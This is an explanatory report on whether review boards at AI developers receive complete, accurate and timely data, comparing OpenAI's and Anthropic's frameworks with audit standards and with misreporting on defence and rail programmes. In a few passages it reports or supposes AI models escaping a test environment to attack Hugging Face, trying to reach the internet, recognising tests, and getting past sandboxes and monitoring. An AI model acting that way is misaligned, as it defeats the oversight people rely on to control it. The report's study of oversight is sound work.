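# Whether internal review boards at AI developers get complete, accurate and timely data

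## The boards that review AI models, and the papers they receive

An internal review board at an AI company decides whether a model is safe to train further, use or release. Its members cannot read the full records of the model's behaviour or rerun its tests, so they rely on papers that colleagues prepare. The companies concerned develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and the larger ones have published frameworks setting out which dangers they test for and who decides what to do about the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. If the papers leave out an important test or arrive after the launch, a board may approve a model that it would otherwise have stopped.

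Some review boards are groups of staff, and others are committees of company directors. "Review papers" are the reports, results and summaries a board receives before it decides.

### Who sits on the boards, and who can overrule them

At OpenAI, a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership, defined by OpenAI as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, then decides. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve for one year. It can decide without the group, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee sits above both and can review decisions and demand information. Only the board itself, which is furthest from the tests, can reverse the chief executive's decision on a release or order a different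 course.

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows from it for training and release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out this arrangement in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026. The officer, a member of staff, also carries out and interprets the policy, approves decisions on models, and receives complaints that the company has broken the policy. This gives one post a great deal of power over information, but staff can instead complain to an executive who does not report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer's own conduct must reach at least one director.

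The directors answer in part to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. When the economist Ben Bernanke joined it in July, Anthropic (2026) stated that the trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity in the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the trust. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, which also lists the national security expert Richard Fontaine as a trustee. The trust has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. On other matters put to shareholders, an entity belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes.

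It is doubtful whether the trust could do much about a particular model. It has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). It would have to work through the directors it appoints, and replacing directors is a slow way to stop a launch. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he regards as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

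A smaller body, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, may matter more. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members in October 2026 as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The governance section of the July policy does not assign the committee any papers or decisions.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the response plan for a model that had reached an alert threshold went to bodies such as the company's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. xAI's draft Risk Management Framework of the same month was much less detailed. It proposed a "risk owner" for each area, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. If that owner reviews the papers alone,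 no other members can notice that something is missing.

### From a training run to a release

During training, a developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, and can test any of them. The tests, called evaluations, are structured trials of what a model can do or tends to do. Many of them now test agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line over many steps. Each agent run produces a transcript of the model's reasoning, tool calls and outputs. The reasoning, which the model writes before or while it acts, is called its chain of thought. A set of evaluations can produce far more of this text than any committee could read, so a board gets scores and a summary.

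OpenAI begins with automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. Each has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates a dangerous level of ability. Testers try to elicit everything an attacker could get from the model by using the strongest settings, the best supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Even so, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how readers interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group can then conclude from the report that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", meaning evidence that takes longer to gather, such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies.

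A Safeguards Report follows for a model that needs one. It describes how severe harm could occur, which safeguard addresses each route to that harm, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains, and "any notable limitations with the information provided". The last item matters to a board because the writers must state the report's gaps. OpenAI does not say in the framework who writes the report. After reading both reports, the group makes a recommendation, which leadership accepts or rejects.

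The sequence applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to internal-use agents that substantially advance the frontier. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model still in development could pose a severe risk before release, the company picks a checkpoint to test. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the sequence covers doubtful cases, but it can do so only if somebody brings them to the group.

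OpenAI's 2025 framework describes safeguards in detail only for models at the lower of its two danger levels, and in 2026 the company's model Astra reached the higher one. The lower level, "High", means that a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while "Critical" means that it could open a new route to such harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, and that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way after Astra neared the Critical level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met it. Anyone reviewing Astra therefore needed a standard from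 outside the 2025 text. *Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require, but it is hard to tell from outside whether the directors had that standard before they had to apply it.

OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review at each stage. Determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from the directors' committee. This wording means that some determinations might never reach the group.

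Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all the company's released models and any internal models the company judges to pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. It includes evaluation results for each model in scope, the protections in place, an overall judgement of risk and the reasons why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's own subject experts draft the report, and colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for approval.

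The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* gives an idea of the kind of material a director has to review. It treats misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, in a chain of eight numbered claims. Several have sub-claims labelled "unlikely", "somewhat likely" and so on. One section covers the review that precedes Anthropic's internal use of a model. In another, Anthropic concedes that models may recognise tests as tests more often than it believes. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, the model family being assessed.

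This form of paper is fairly new. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the older policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic now relies more on analysis and argument, on the ground that nobody can yet specify in much detail which tests will be decisive. That may well be true, but the change makes the board's task harder. A director can check fairly easily whether a score has passed a threshold, but the force of an argument depends on evidence that the writers chose to include, and a director who has seen only the argument cannot judge what they left out.

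Both companies' review papers are separate from the system card, the public document that accompanies a new model. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to publish its findings with each frontier release, though it may redact or summarise them. Anthropic publishes system cards and a redacted Risk Report, and gives the full report to at least 200 employees. Companies also write public documents for other readers, such as the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) introduced in May to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. A well-made system card is evidence that the company did certain tests, but only weak evidence of what information the board had and when.

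### What the frameworks promise a board

The published frameworks differ most in when the papers arrive, as a comparison of the bodies at the two companies makes plain.

| Review board | Papers it receives | When | Right to ask for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Capabilities Report, Safeguards Report, "all other relevant materials" | Before deployment | Deep dives, further tests of safeguards, outside expert opinions |
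| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | "Visibility into processes"; no fixed list | No fixed time | Reports and information from leadership |
| Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Report with internal comments and any outside ones | Before approval | No separate right, but they run the process |
| Anthropic: board of directors | Approved Risk Report, the decision, internal comments; quarterly updates on complaints | Promptly after approval | None in the policy |
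| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approved Risk Report, the decision, internal comments; regular briefings | Promptly after approval | An external review of all or part of a Risk Report |

OpenAI's committee of directors has a broad right to information, but it has to know what to ask for, and it asks the people whose decisions it oversees. The framework gives it no standing right to question the testers or to see results that leadership has not passed on. OpenAI keeps a record of the papers that go to the Safety Advisory Group and of the group's reasoning, and employees may request a summary of results and recommendations. A director could presumably obtain the whole record, but the framework doesn't require anyone to send it.

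Anthropic is more specific about what its directors receive. It sends internal critics' comments to the directors and the trust with the Risk Report, which gives them some protection against a report that plays down disagreement. It also tells the directors every quarter about alleged breaches of the policy, including those it could not substantiate, and promptly about any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. The directors also get the company's roadmap of safety goals, which it updates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed, on 6 October, a goal on attacking its own safeguards and removed it from the list on 19 October.

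The weakness is that Anthropic's directors and trustees ordinarily learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. An important exception applies when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because rival systems exist anyway. The board and the trust must then both approve the Risk Report. If the company starts using a new model internally between two reports, the policy provides for an explanation in the next report, which may come months later.

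Models are also released between reports. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, about three months after the August report. The policy calls for a separate published analysis of a new model only when Anthropic determines that the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy contains no promise that the directors will receive a paper before such a launch.

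External review also comes late. Outside reviewers get the Risk Report within a week of the directors receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the external review before the board's. External review is required only if the trust requests it, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

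Neither company commits to giving directors a list of every evaluation that staff ran (including those they abandoned or repeated), access to a sample of transcripts, or a minimum number of days between receiving the papers and making the decision. The published frameworks are only a minimum, since directors also have rights under company law and a committee may have a stricter private charter. But outsiders cannot tell from the frameworks whether a board has good information or just accepts what it is given, and staff who prepare the papers have no public rule to cite when they are under pressure to meet a launch date.

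### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026, a dispute broke out over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which had assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks, the question a Capabilities Report has to answer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which relied on the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, the company's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

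An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

The two accounts have much in common. In both, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, and in neither does the risk work stop. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. The accounts differ on whether the remaining staff still form one team.

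The Next Web's main worry is that no single team now has a complete view of the risks, though it gives due weight to the case for spreading the work out. A central risk team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, and an analyst who sits beside the engineers may find out sooner what a model can do. The lack of a complete view matters in practice to a review board because some dangers span several subjects. OpenAI notes that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy could get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which would weaken the company's ability to track and limit every other risk. A biology specialist who relies on that monitoring and a cyber specialist who studies attacks on outside targets could each write a sound assessment and miss the connection. Jain is the obvious person to connect their findings, but neither account makes clear whether her staff combine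 the separate assessments into one paper or leave that to the Safety Advisory Group.

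## What complete, accurate and timely mean for a review board

Auditors and bank supervisors had to define good data long before AI companies set up review boards, and their definitions suit an AI developer with small changes. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, needed to know when its staff could rely on figures from the agencies they were auditing. The Basel Committee, in which national bank supervisors agree on common standards, wrote its standard, known as BCBS 239, after the financial crisis that began in 2007. Many banks had been unable to add up their risks quickly across all their subsidiaries and business lines.

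### The three properties

GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019) defines completeness as the extent to which relevant records and the fields within them, such as dates, "are present and sufficiently populated". An incident log could list every incident and still be incomplete because half its entries don't name the model version involved. The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013) also requires relevant data from all of a firm's units. For a review board, completeness is the share of relevant events, tests and systems that the review papers cover. Papers on a company's models would be incomplete if they covered the models on sale but left out an internal-only model, which staff use but the company does not intend to release.

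The Basel Committee defines accuracy as the "closeness of agreement" between a record and the value it represents. The definition applies to the final report as well as the underlying data, so a misleading summary fails it even if the database is correct. For a review board, this means the papers it receives must match what happened or what testers measured. Precise results can still be inaccurate. Faulty scoring software, for example, might give a model 12% on every rerun when the true figure is 40%.

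GAO's guide does not count timeliness as part of reliability, perhaps because auditors mostly review past events. The Basel Committee defines timeliness as having data soon enough to produce reports on a set schedule. That is too weak for decisions about releasing a model, since a monthly report can be on schedule and still arrive two weeks after the launch. The Committee sets a better standard elsewhere in the same document, where it says reports should reach decision-makers "in a time that allows for an appropriate response". By that standard, data is timely if it arrives while the board can still change the decision it informs. Anthropic's Risk Reports ordinarily reach the directors too late for the approval itself, though perhaps in time for a decision to restrict the model.

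Any one of these properties can fail while the other two hold. Suppose staff read 500 transcripts and find a forbidden action in five of them. The 1% rate is accurate for those transcripts, but if they all came from short coding tasks, the board's data is incomplete because it omits long agent runs, where trouble may be more likely. A report might also list all 40 incidents from a quarter but mislead the board by wrongly labelling a model's escape from its test environment "low severity". Even a complete and accurate list is of little use in a release decision if the board receives it the morning after the launch.

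GAO advises auditors to test completeness by taking a sample of source documents and looking for each one in the database. To test accuracy, they trace database entries back to the sources. A director who checks every statement in a review paper against its evidence is testing only accuracy, and won't find an incident that nobody wrote down.

Completeness and accuracy also conflict with timeliness when time is short. The Basel Committee accepts trade-offs in exceptional circumstances, such as an urgent request about a new risk, provided that they do not materially affect decisions and that the board knows about them. An incomplete warning, clearly marked as such, is probably more useful to a board about to approve a launch than a thorough account three weeks later.

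### Transparency, validity and honesty

Giving a board good data is different from being transparent with the public, since a company can publish a great deal and tell its directors little, or do the reverse. Directors may need details of a security weakness that would help attackers if published. The Basel Committee expects reports to reach the right people while remaining confidential.

A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. GAO's *Managing For Results* (2000) listed validity beside accuracy and completeness. GAO's 2009 guide defined reliability as accuracy and completeness alone, and the 2019 edition brought validity back under the name "applicability for audit purpose". It is useful to keep validity separate from the other properties because better reporting can't fix an invalid test. A company could record every score on a chemistry quiz correctly and send the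 scores to its board on time, and the quiz might still be a poor guide to whether the model can help someone make a weapon. AI evaluations have validity problems of their own.

The three properties also do not depend on whether the reporter is honest. An honest engineer will send wrong figures if the logging software drops events, and a dishonest manager can mislead a board by choosing which true figures to report. Under the US government auditing standards, which GAO reproduces in its guide, auditors should assume that management is "neither dishonest nor of unquestioned honesty". Directors would benefit from making the same assumption, because it lets them routinely ask for the underlying records without accusing anyone.

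GAO also lets its auditors reach one of three verdicts on data: sufficiently reliable for the purpose, not sufficiently reliable, or of undetermined reliability. The last applies when, for example, auditors cannot access the source or someone has deleted the original files. GAO does not accept poor planning as a reason to use such data, and it tells auditors to be prepared to ask for more time when data arrives late. A review board facing a launch date also needs to be able to call data undetermined. Otherwise, directors may treat a paper as sound because they found nothing wrong with it, even though they had no means of checking it.

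### Who decides what matters

No board could read a record of everything, so complete data has to mean all the data that matters. Accountants call a fact material if it could change the decision of someone relying on the report. The Basel Committee lets a bank leave information out only in exceptional cases, and only if the omission does not affect the bank's decisions. GAO instead suggests setting the data aside and asking whether the remaining evidence would still support the finding.

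Someone outside the board must guess how its members would react to a fact they will never see, and if the guess is wrong, the board has no way to find out. An engineer may innocently leave out an agent's blocked attempt to reach the internet because nothing got through, when a director deciding on wider internal use would have wanted to know that the agent tried. Ten teams may also each see one blocked attempt and consider it trivial, and only someone who sees all ten can notice a pattern. For this reason, the Basel Committee tells banks to consider not only the number and size of the items they omit, but also the type of risk and the possible effect on later decisions. Banks must also be able to explain what they left out.

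The Committee makes a bank's board responsible for deciding what information it needs. An AI company's board could do the same by ruling in advance that its papers must include every attempt by a model to get past a control, whatever the outcome. It could also ask for a list of the categories that the writers of the papers excluded, with a count and a reason for each. Both measures would still require judgement, because someone has to decide whether an event belongs in a category, and nobody can write a rule for a kind of event they have not imagined.

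### Whether more data would overwhelm the board

A reasonable objection is that directors have only a few hours, and each added page makes them more likely to miss the important one. A manager could even hide something by sending too much. The Basel Committee was aware of this danger and opened its standard with T. S. Eliot's line "Where is the knowledge we have lost in information?"

The Basel Committee says the form of a report should suit the reader. It expects reports to the top of an organisation to contain more aggregation and more explanation than those lower down. It also wants banks to ask readers periodically whether they are getting the right amount of information, and to let them "drill down" from a summary into the detail. A short report can therefore be complete, and one line can cover 900 routine events if the board can call up the records behind it.

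This answers most of the objection, except that directors can look further only into things the summary mentions. A writer can safely shorten the account of each kind of event, but if the summary omits a whole kind, no director will know to ask about it.

### How long banks have taken

Large banks have found the Basel standard very hard to meet. The Committee published it in January 2013 and set a deadline of January 2016 for the banks that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had identified as globally important in 2011 or 2012. *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) gives supervisors' ratings of 31 globally important banks, based on data from June 2022. Only two banks complied fully with every principle, and no principle had full compliance from all 31. The previous progress report, in April 2020,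 had found no fully compliant bank. Between 2019 and 2022, the average ratings for timeliness and for the accuracy of reports fell, while the rating for completeness hardly changed.

The count of two makes the banks look worse than they are, because most had reached at least "largely compliant", meaning only minor work remained. Part of the decline may also reflect closer scrutiny by supervisors. But the Basel Committee describes improvement programmes that often lacked enough money and attention from directors, and banks still struggling with old, fragmented computer systems. Some banks considered themselves fully compliant while they were in the middle of years-long repairs to their data. Any company that grades its own reporting could make the same mistake.

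More recent evidence points the same way, although it includes no new count. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) notes that some banks still struggle to produce timely, accurate and complete reports at short notice, particularly in a crisis. According to *EZB*, in the Austrian magazine trend, the European Central Bank imposed new measures on 78 banks in 2026, partly to correct weak risk data.

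An AI developer might get complete, accurate and timely data sooner than most big banks because it is younger and has fewer inherited systems. But a bank has a contract or ledger entry for every loan, so it knows what to count, while a developer must first notice that something in a long transcript is worth recording.

### A worked example of what reaches the board

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 events happen at a company in a quarter that a fully informed board would want to take into account. The company's systems log 90% of them. Staff recognise 60% of the logged events as incidents and escalate half of those to someone with authority to act. The review papers include 80% of the escalated incidents.

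1,000 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 216

| Stage | Share that passes | Events left | Total reaching the board if this stage alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 90% | 900 | 240 |
| Recognition | 60% | 540 | 360 |
| Escalation | 50% | 270 | 432 |
| Review papers | 80% | 216 | 270 |

Perfect review papers would raise the total only to 270, because the writers cannot include events they never heard about. Raising recognition from 60% to 90% would bring the total to 324. Raising escalation, the weakest stage here, to 90% instead would bring it to about 389. A company that redesigns the papers because its board is poorly informed is therefore improving a late stage, where there is little to gain in this example.

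The writers would also overestimate how complete their papers are. They received 270 events and reported 216, so they could truthfully tell the directors that the papers covered 80% of escalated incidents, even though they covered only 21.6% of the events that mattered. Nobody can calculate the second figure from the papers alone, and even estimating it takes statistical checks for missing incidents.

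In the example so far, all events are equally likely to be recognised, but familiar ones are probably recognised more often. People and automated filters pick out incidents largely by how closely they resemble earlier ones, so a new kind of event may look like noise or an ordinary software fault. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 events are familiar and 100 are unusual. The systems log 90% of each, or 810 and 90 respectively. Staff then recognise 520 of the familiar events but only 20 of the unusual ones. The total is still 540, and with the same losses at the later stages, the board still receives 216 events. Of these, 208 are familiar and eight are unusual, so unusual events make up less than 4% of what the board receives, compared with 10% of all events.

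This can badly distort a board's estimate of danger. If half the unusual events were serious and none of the familiar ones were, the true share of serious events would be 5%. The board would see four serious events in 216, or just under 2%, even though every statement in its papers was correct. The bias can run the other way when an unusual event is also spectacular, such as a model taking down a company's website, because people will notice it. The events most likely to be missing from the board's papers are those that are new and seem harmless at the time.

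Better recognition will not necessarily bring more unusual events to the board. Suppose the company trains its staff on past incidents and overall recognition rises to 90%, but staff improve only at recognising familiar events. They now recognise 790 of those and the same 20 unusual ones. The board receives 324 events, up from 216, but only eight of them are unusual, as before.

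## How large public programmes misreported cost, schedule and performance

Official auditors in the United States and Britain keep finding the same faults in the data that large public programmes send to the bodies overseeing them. Some programmes have no baseline (a fixed plan or reference value for judging later performance), and others replace theirs partway through, which hides earlier cost growth. Some programmes are missing from the reports. Contractors' figures reach the overseers without anyone checking them, different reports use the same word to mean different things, and some data is too old to be useful by the time a decision is due.

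The best evidence of misreporting comes from audits that compare the figures an overseer received with figures the auditors calculated from the organisation's own records, as GAO did for the US Missile Defense Agency. An overrun alone doesn't prove misreporting, because a tunnel can cost more than planned for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

### Baselines that start again from zero

The US Missile Defense Agency builds radars, interceptors and software to find and destroy enemy missiles, and it received more than $174 billion between 2002 and 2021. When Congress decides the agency's funding, it relies partly on an annual report that compares each programme's cost with its baseline. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2022) examined seven programmes and found that the agency had revised the baselines of three, one of them three times. After a revision, the agency compared costs only with the newest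 baseline. If a hypothetical $100 million programme grew to $150 million, got a new baseline at that level and then grew by another $10 million, the report would show it $10 million over its baseline, although it was $60 million over the original one.

The agency reported that the cost of its missile defence site in Poland had risen by $90 million, when the rise from the original baseline was $121 million. For Aegis, a defence system used on land and at sea, the agency split one baseline covering three software upgrades into three separate ones without showing how it had divided the costs. It reported a $664 million rise in the development costs of one upgrade, but GAO reconciled the three new baselines and found a rise of $1.5 billion.

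When a programme's baseline closed, agency policy also allowed staff to move its remaining costs to the next programme. Other costs were removed from the baselines entirely, mostly because the armed services would pay them. The auditors added these costs back for three systems.

| System | Cost against plan, as reported | After tracing costs moved between baselines | After adding costs moved elsewhere |
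|---|---|---|---|
| AN/TPY-2, a transportable radar | about $11.5bn under | $750m under | about $4.8bn over |
| Ground-based Midcourse Defense, interceptors based in silos | nearly $11bn under | $201m over | at least $2.3bn over |
| THAAD, a mobile interceptor system | $8.5bn under | $1.2bn over | about $3.2bn over |

Added together, the agency's reports showed the three systems about $31 billion under plan. Tracing costs between baselines shows an overrun of about $650 million instead. The last column raises the overrun to about $10 billion, but this figure is more debatable because much of the added amount is running costs that the armed services were due to pay anyway.

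The Department of Defense refused to require every report to include a comparison with the original baseline. It argued that the original plan is a poor guide because the programmes change constantly to meet new military needs. This is a fair point, because if the military asks for more radars, part of the higher cost pays for them. GAO replied that decision-makers need to see how the expected investment has grown, whatever the reason, so that they can cancel a programme that has become too expensive. The department also said that the law was satisfied, because the agency interpreted the statute's "initial" baseline to include a revised one.

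In December 2022, Congress changed the law to require the agency to compare costs with the original baseline in every report, even if it has since revised the baseline, and to give the total cost of each system. The agency began doing both in April 2024, and GAO has closed all six of its recommendations as implemented. The department had rejected the two recommendations that Congress made law, so it is doubtful that the auditors would have succeeded without legislation.

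### Programmes missing from the reports

The same agency also sent Congress seven reports on its flight tests between March 2017 and September 2020. The reports covered 70 tests but included costs for only 32. They accounted for about $1.3 billion, while the agency had requested at least $3.5 billion for flight testing over the period. Part of the gap may be money that the agency requested but never spent.

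Most of the omissions came from how the agency chose which tests to report. Each report covered the tests planned for a 180-day period. To decide which tests fell within that period, the agency mainly used a newer test plan than the one behind its budget request, and some tests had since been postponed or removed. Its report on late fiscal 2020 left out a major operational test for this reason. Yet the agency starts spending on a test up to two years ahead, and GAO found that it had spent nearly $160 million on omitted tests. Congress could see what the completed tests cost but very little of what the agency had spent on tests that it delayed or cancelled.

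Congress then renewed the expired reporting requirement for another five years. It specified which test plan the agency must use and required the agency to report planned and actual costs for every test, including cancelled ones. GAO expects this to make the reporting more complete.

The US Department of Homeland Security left entire programmes without cost oversight. Its Acquisition Review Board reviews the department's largest purchases, which include ships, screening equipment and computer systems. In 2013, the department waived its documentation requirements for 42 programmes already in use. GAO later found that the department had no structure for overseeing these programmes' costs and that all but one lacked an approved cost estimate. Running a system after delivery can account for more than 80% of its total cost, so the department lacked oversight during the years when it might spend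 most of the money. Without an estimate to compare spending against, nobody can say how large any overspending was. GAO recommended that the department produce operating cost estimates for such programmes and decide who was responsible for tracking those costs.

The department had even less information about its smaller purchases. FedScoop's *DHS components couldn’t identify all of their non-major acquisitions, audit says* describes an audit in which GAO asked the department's component agencies for a list of these purchases. GAO could establish a minimum number from their answers but could not reliably determine the actual number.

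### Plans that did not exist

In 2012, GAO found that most major programmes at the Department of Homeland Security lacked reliable cost estimates, realistic schedules and agreed baselines. Officials attributed this to a culture that put carrying out missions quickly ahead of sound purchasing. That September, GAO recommended that every programme get an approved baseline, and the department agreed. About three years later, GAO still could not assess six of 22 major programmes because the department's leaders had not approved the baselines its own policy required. Only two of the other 16 were on track.

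Progress since then has been uneven. Defense Daily's *GAO Sees Improvements in Major DHS Acquisition Programs* reported that 11 of 25 programmes were meeting their targets a year later, but that six still had no baseline. The department updated its policy in March 2016, and a later audit found baselines for 21 of 27 programmes. According to HSToday, the auditors could generally trace the cost and performance goals in those baselines to source documents, but not the schedule goals. By the end of fiscal 2025, GAO counted approved baselines for 19 of 27 programmes, or 70%, compared with 73% in the audit that found six missing. The samples differ, and some newer programmes may not have been due to have a baseline yet, but the recommendation has not produced a baseline for every large programme.

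Reporting against a baseline can still give an inaccurate picture. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2021) reported that 19 of 24 programmes were meeting their "currently established goals" in September 2020, but that 10 had breached their cost or schedule goals during that fiscal year. At least five programmes were therefore in both groups. A programme can get back on track by recovering lost time or by adopting easier goals, and a count of programmes on track does not show which happened.

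Crossrail Ltd managed the construction of Crossrail, a new railway under London sponsored by Transport for London and the Department for Transport, and aimed to open the central section in December 2018. The Railway Magazine's *‘Unrealistic’ Crossrail bosses to blame for delays* reports that the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government, found that the company had no sufficiently detailed delivery plan until late 2018. By then it was already clear that the railway would be very late and well over budget. The London Assembly's *Assembly response to NAO report on Crossrail* (2019) highlights the NAO's finding that a fixation on the opening date had influenced decisions.

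A detailed plan shows a sponsor which jobs depend on others. Without one, Crossrail's managers could report that a station was nearly complete even if the remaining work included the wiring and testing that everything else depended on. The sponsors therefore could not reliably tell when the December date became impossible to meet.

The National Audit Office's *Completing Crossrail* (2019) reports that available funding had risen from £14.8 billion to £17.6 billion and that the central section was then due to open between October 2020 and March 2021. In Ayres (2019), *The challenge of completing Crossrail*, a manager at the audit office attributes many of the problems to the complexity of the programme and the company's handling of it, so the missing plan cannot be blamed for all of the extra funding and delay.

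Crossrail Ltd had a new plan by the middle of 2019, but it also proved wrong. The National Audit Office's *Crossrail* (2021) put the forecast cost at £18.9 billion, up £1.9 billion in about two years, and the opening up to 20 months later than in the 2019 report. A realistic plan lets a sponsor notice delays sooner but does not prevent them.

### Figures that nobody challenged

Most information about a large project comes from the people building it, who know the most about it and have the most to lose from bad news. On HS2, a high-speed railway from London to the West Midlands, cost figures passed from contractors to a government-funded company, HS2 Ltd, then through its board to the Department for Transport and ministers. Stewart (2025), in *Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review*, found that many people along this chain checked the figures, but they mainly checked how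 staff had produced them and seldom whether they were plausible. A team can follow every step of an estimating procedure and still get the wrong total if a contractor has assumed that its crews will work faster than any crew has before.

An outside review of HS2's cost estimates, which Stewart drew on, similarly found that the estimate depended too much on what suppliers submitted and that the company did not do enough to challenge the overall result. A panel of outside reviewers examined the main construction contracts eight times before the company signed them and only once afterwards.

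The directors could not easily make up for this. Lovegrove (2026), in *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector*, quotes a board member who in 2019 called the data in the board's papers "a veil" that made bad news hard to identify. Two years later, another review of the board still found the papers unwieldy and inconsistent. The government received information based on the same company data, so ministers, officials and directors could all look at a figure and accept it without providing three independent checks.

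Ministers decided in early 2020 to go ahead with construction. On 21 January, officials advised the prime minister, the chancellor and the transport secretary that the proposed budget for the line to the West Midlands would absorb the cost increases seen in 70–75% of comparable projects. This implied that ministers needed to worry only if HS2 did as badly as the worst quarter of such projects. Lovegrove considers that the information was not good enough to make this comparison reliably. The officials warned that costs might rise further but gave little sense of how far.

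The government set a limit of £45 billion for HS2 in 2019 prices, including £10 billion for contingencies. By June 2024, HS2 Ltd estimated the cost at £54–66 billion in the same prices, £9–21 billion above the limit. Civil Service World's *HS2 reset* reports that the estimate had reached £87.7–102.7 billion in 2025 prices by May 2026, and that the first trains would run in 2036 at the earliest.

Unchecked figures explain only part of this increase. Stewart also blames inflation, political interference, an ambition to build the best railway in the world, and contracts signed before the designs were ready. In January 2020 Lord Berkeley, the vice-chair of a government review of HS2, published a dissenting report with cost estimates much closer to the eventual ones than the company's were. The rest of the panel rejected his estimates, and Lovegrove accepts that there was good reason to doubt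 his method. To choose correctly between Berkeley's estimates and the company's poorly founded one, ministers would have needed someone able to test the underlying assumptions.

The Stewart review recommended putting experts inside the programme to challenge the figures and setting up a small board with outside members to examine the cost estimate. The Department for Transport accepted all the recommendations in June 2025 and reduced the amounts that HS2 Ltd could commit without approval. The new estimate followed eleven months later. It will take several more years of estimates to show whether HS2 Ltd has become better at challenging its suppliers.

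Stewart contrasts HS2 with Thames Tideway, a large sewer tunnel in London. Tideway's directors and executives spent three days going through its cost estimate before using it as the baseline in the contracts. The project also had private investors, who would lose money if the estimate was wrong. But Tideway was smaller than any one of HS2's main construction contracts, and a board could hardly examine all of HS2 in three days. This is one reason Stewart wanted smaller boards for particular subjects.

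### Changed definitions and old data

Overseers can't tell whether a programme is getting better or worse if its reports change what they measure. The Missile Defense Agency's flight-test reports gave planned costs for tests in fiscal 2017. Later reports gave actual spending to date plus an estimate of what remained. The second method was an improvement, since planned costs had understated the cost of two tests by nearly $80 million in total. But neither set of reports showed planned and actual costs for the same test, so Congress could not tell whether the agency was keeping to its plans.

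The agency had a long history of such changes. GAO's *Missile Defense*, an earlier audit with the same title, counted at least three successive strategies for developing and buying its systems, each with a different structure for reporting cost, schedule and performance. Each change made it harder to connect the old plans to the new ones. In 2009, the agency also removed important schedule and performance goals from its annual report, so GAO could carry out only a more limited assessment. Even a well-meant change of definition can make it impossible to follow a trend unless someone recalculates the old figures on the new basis.

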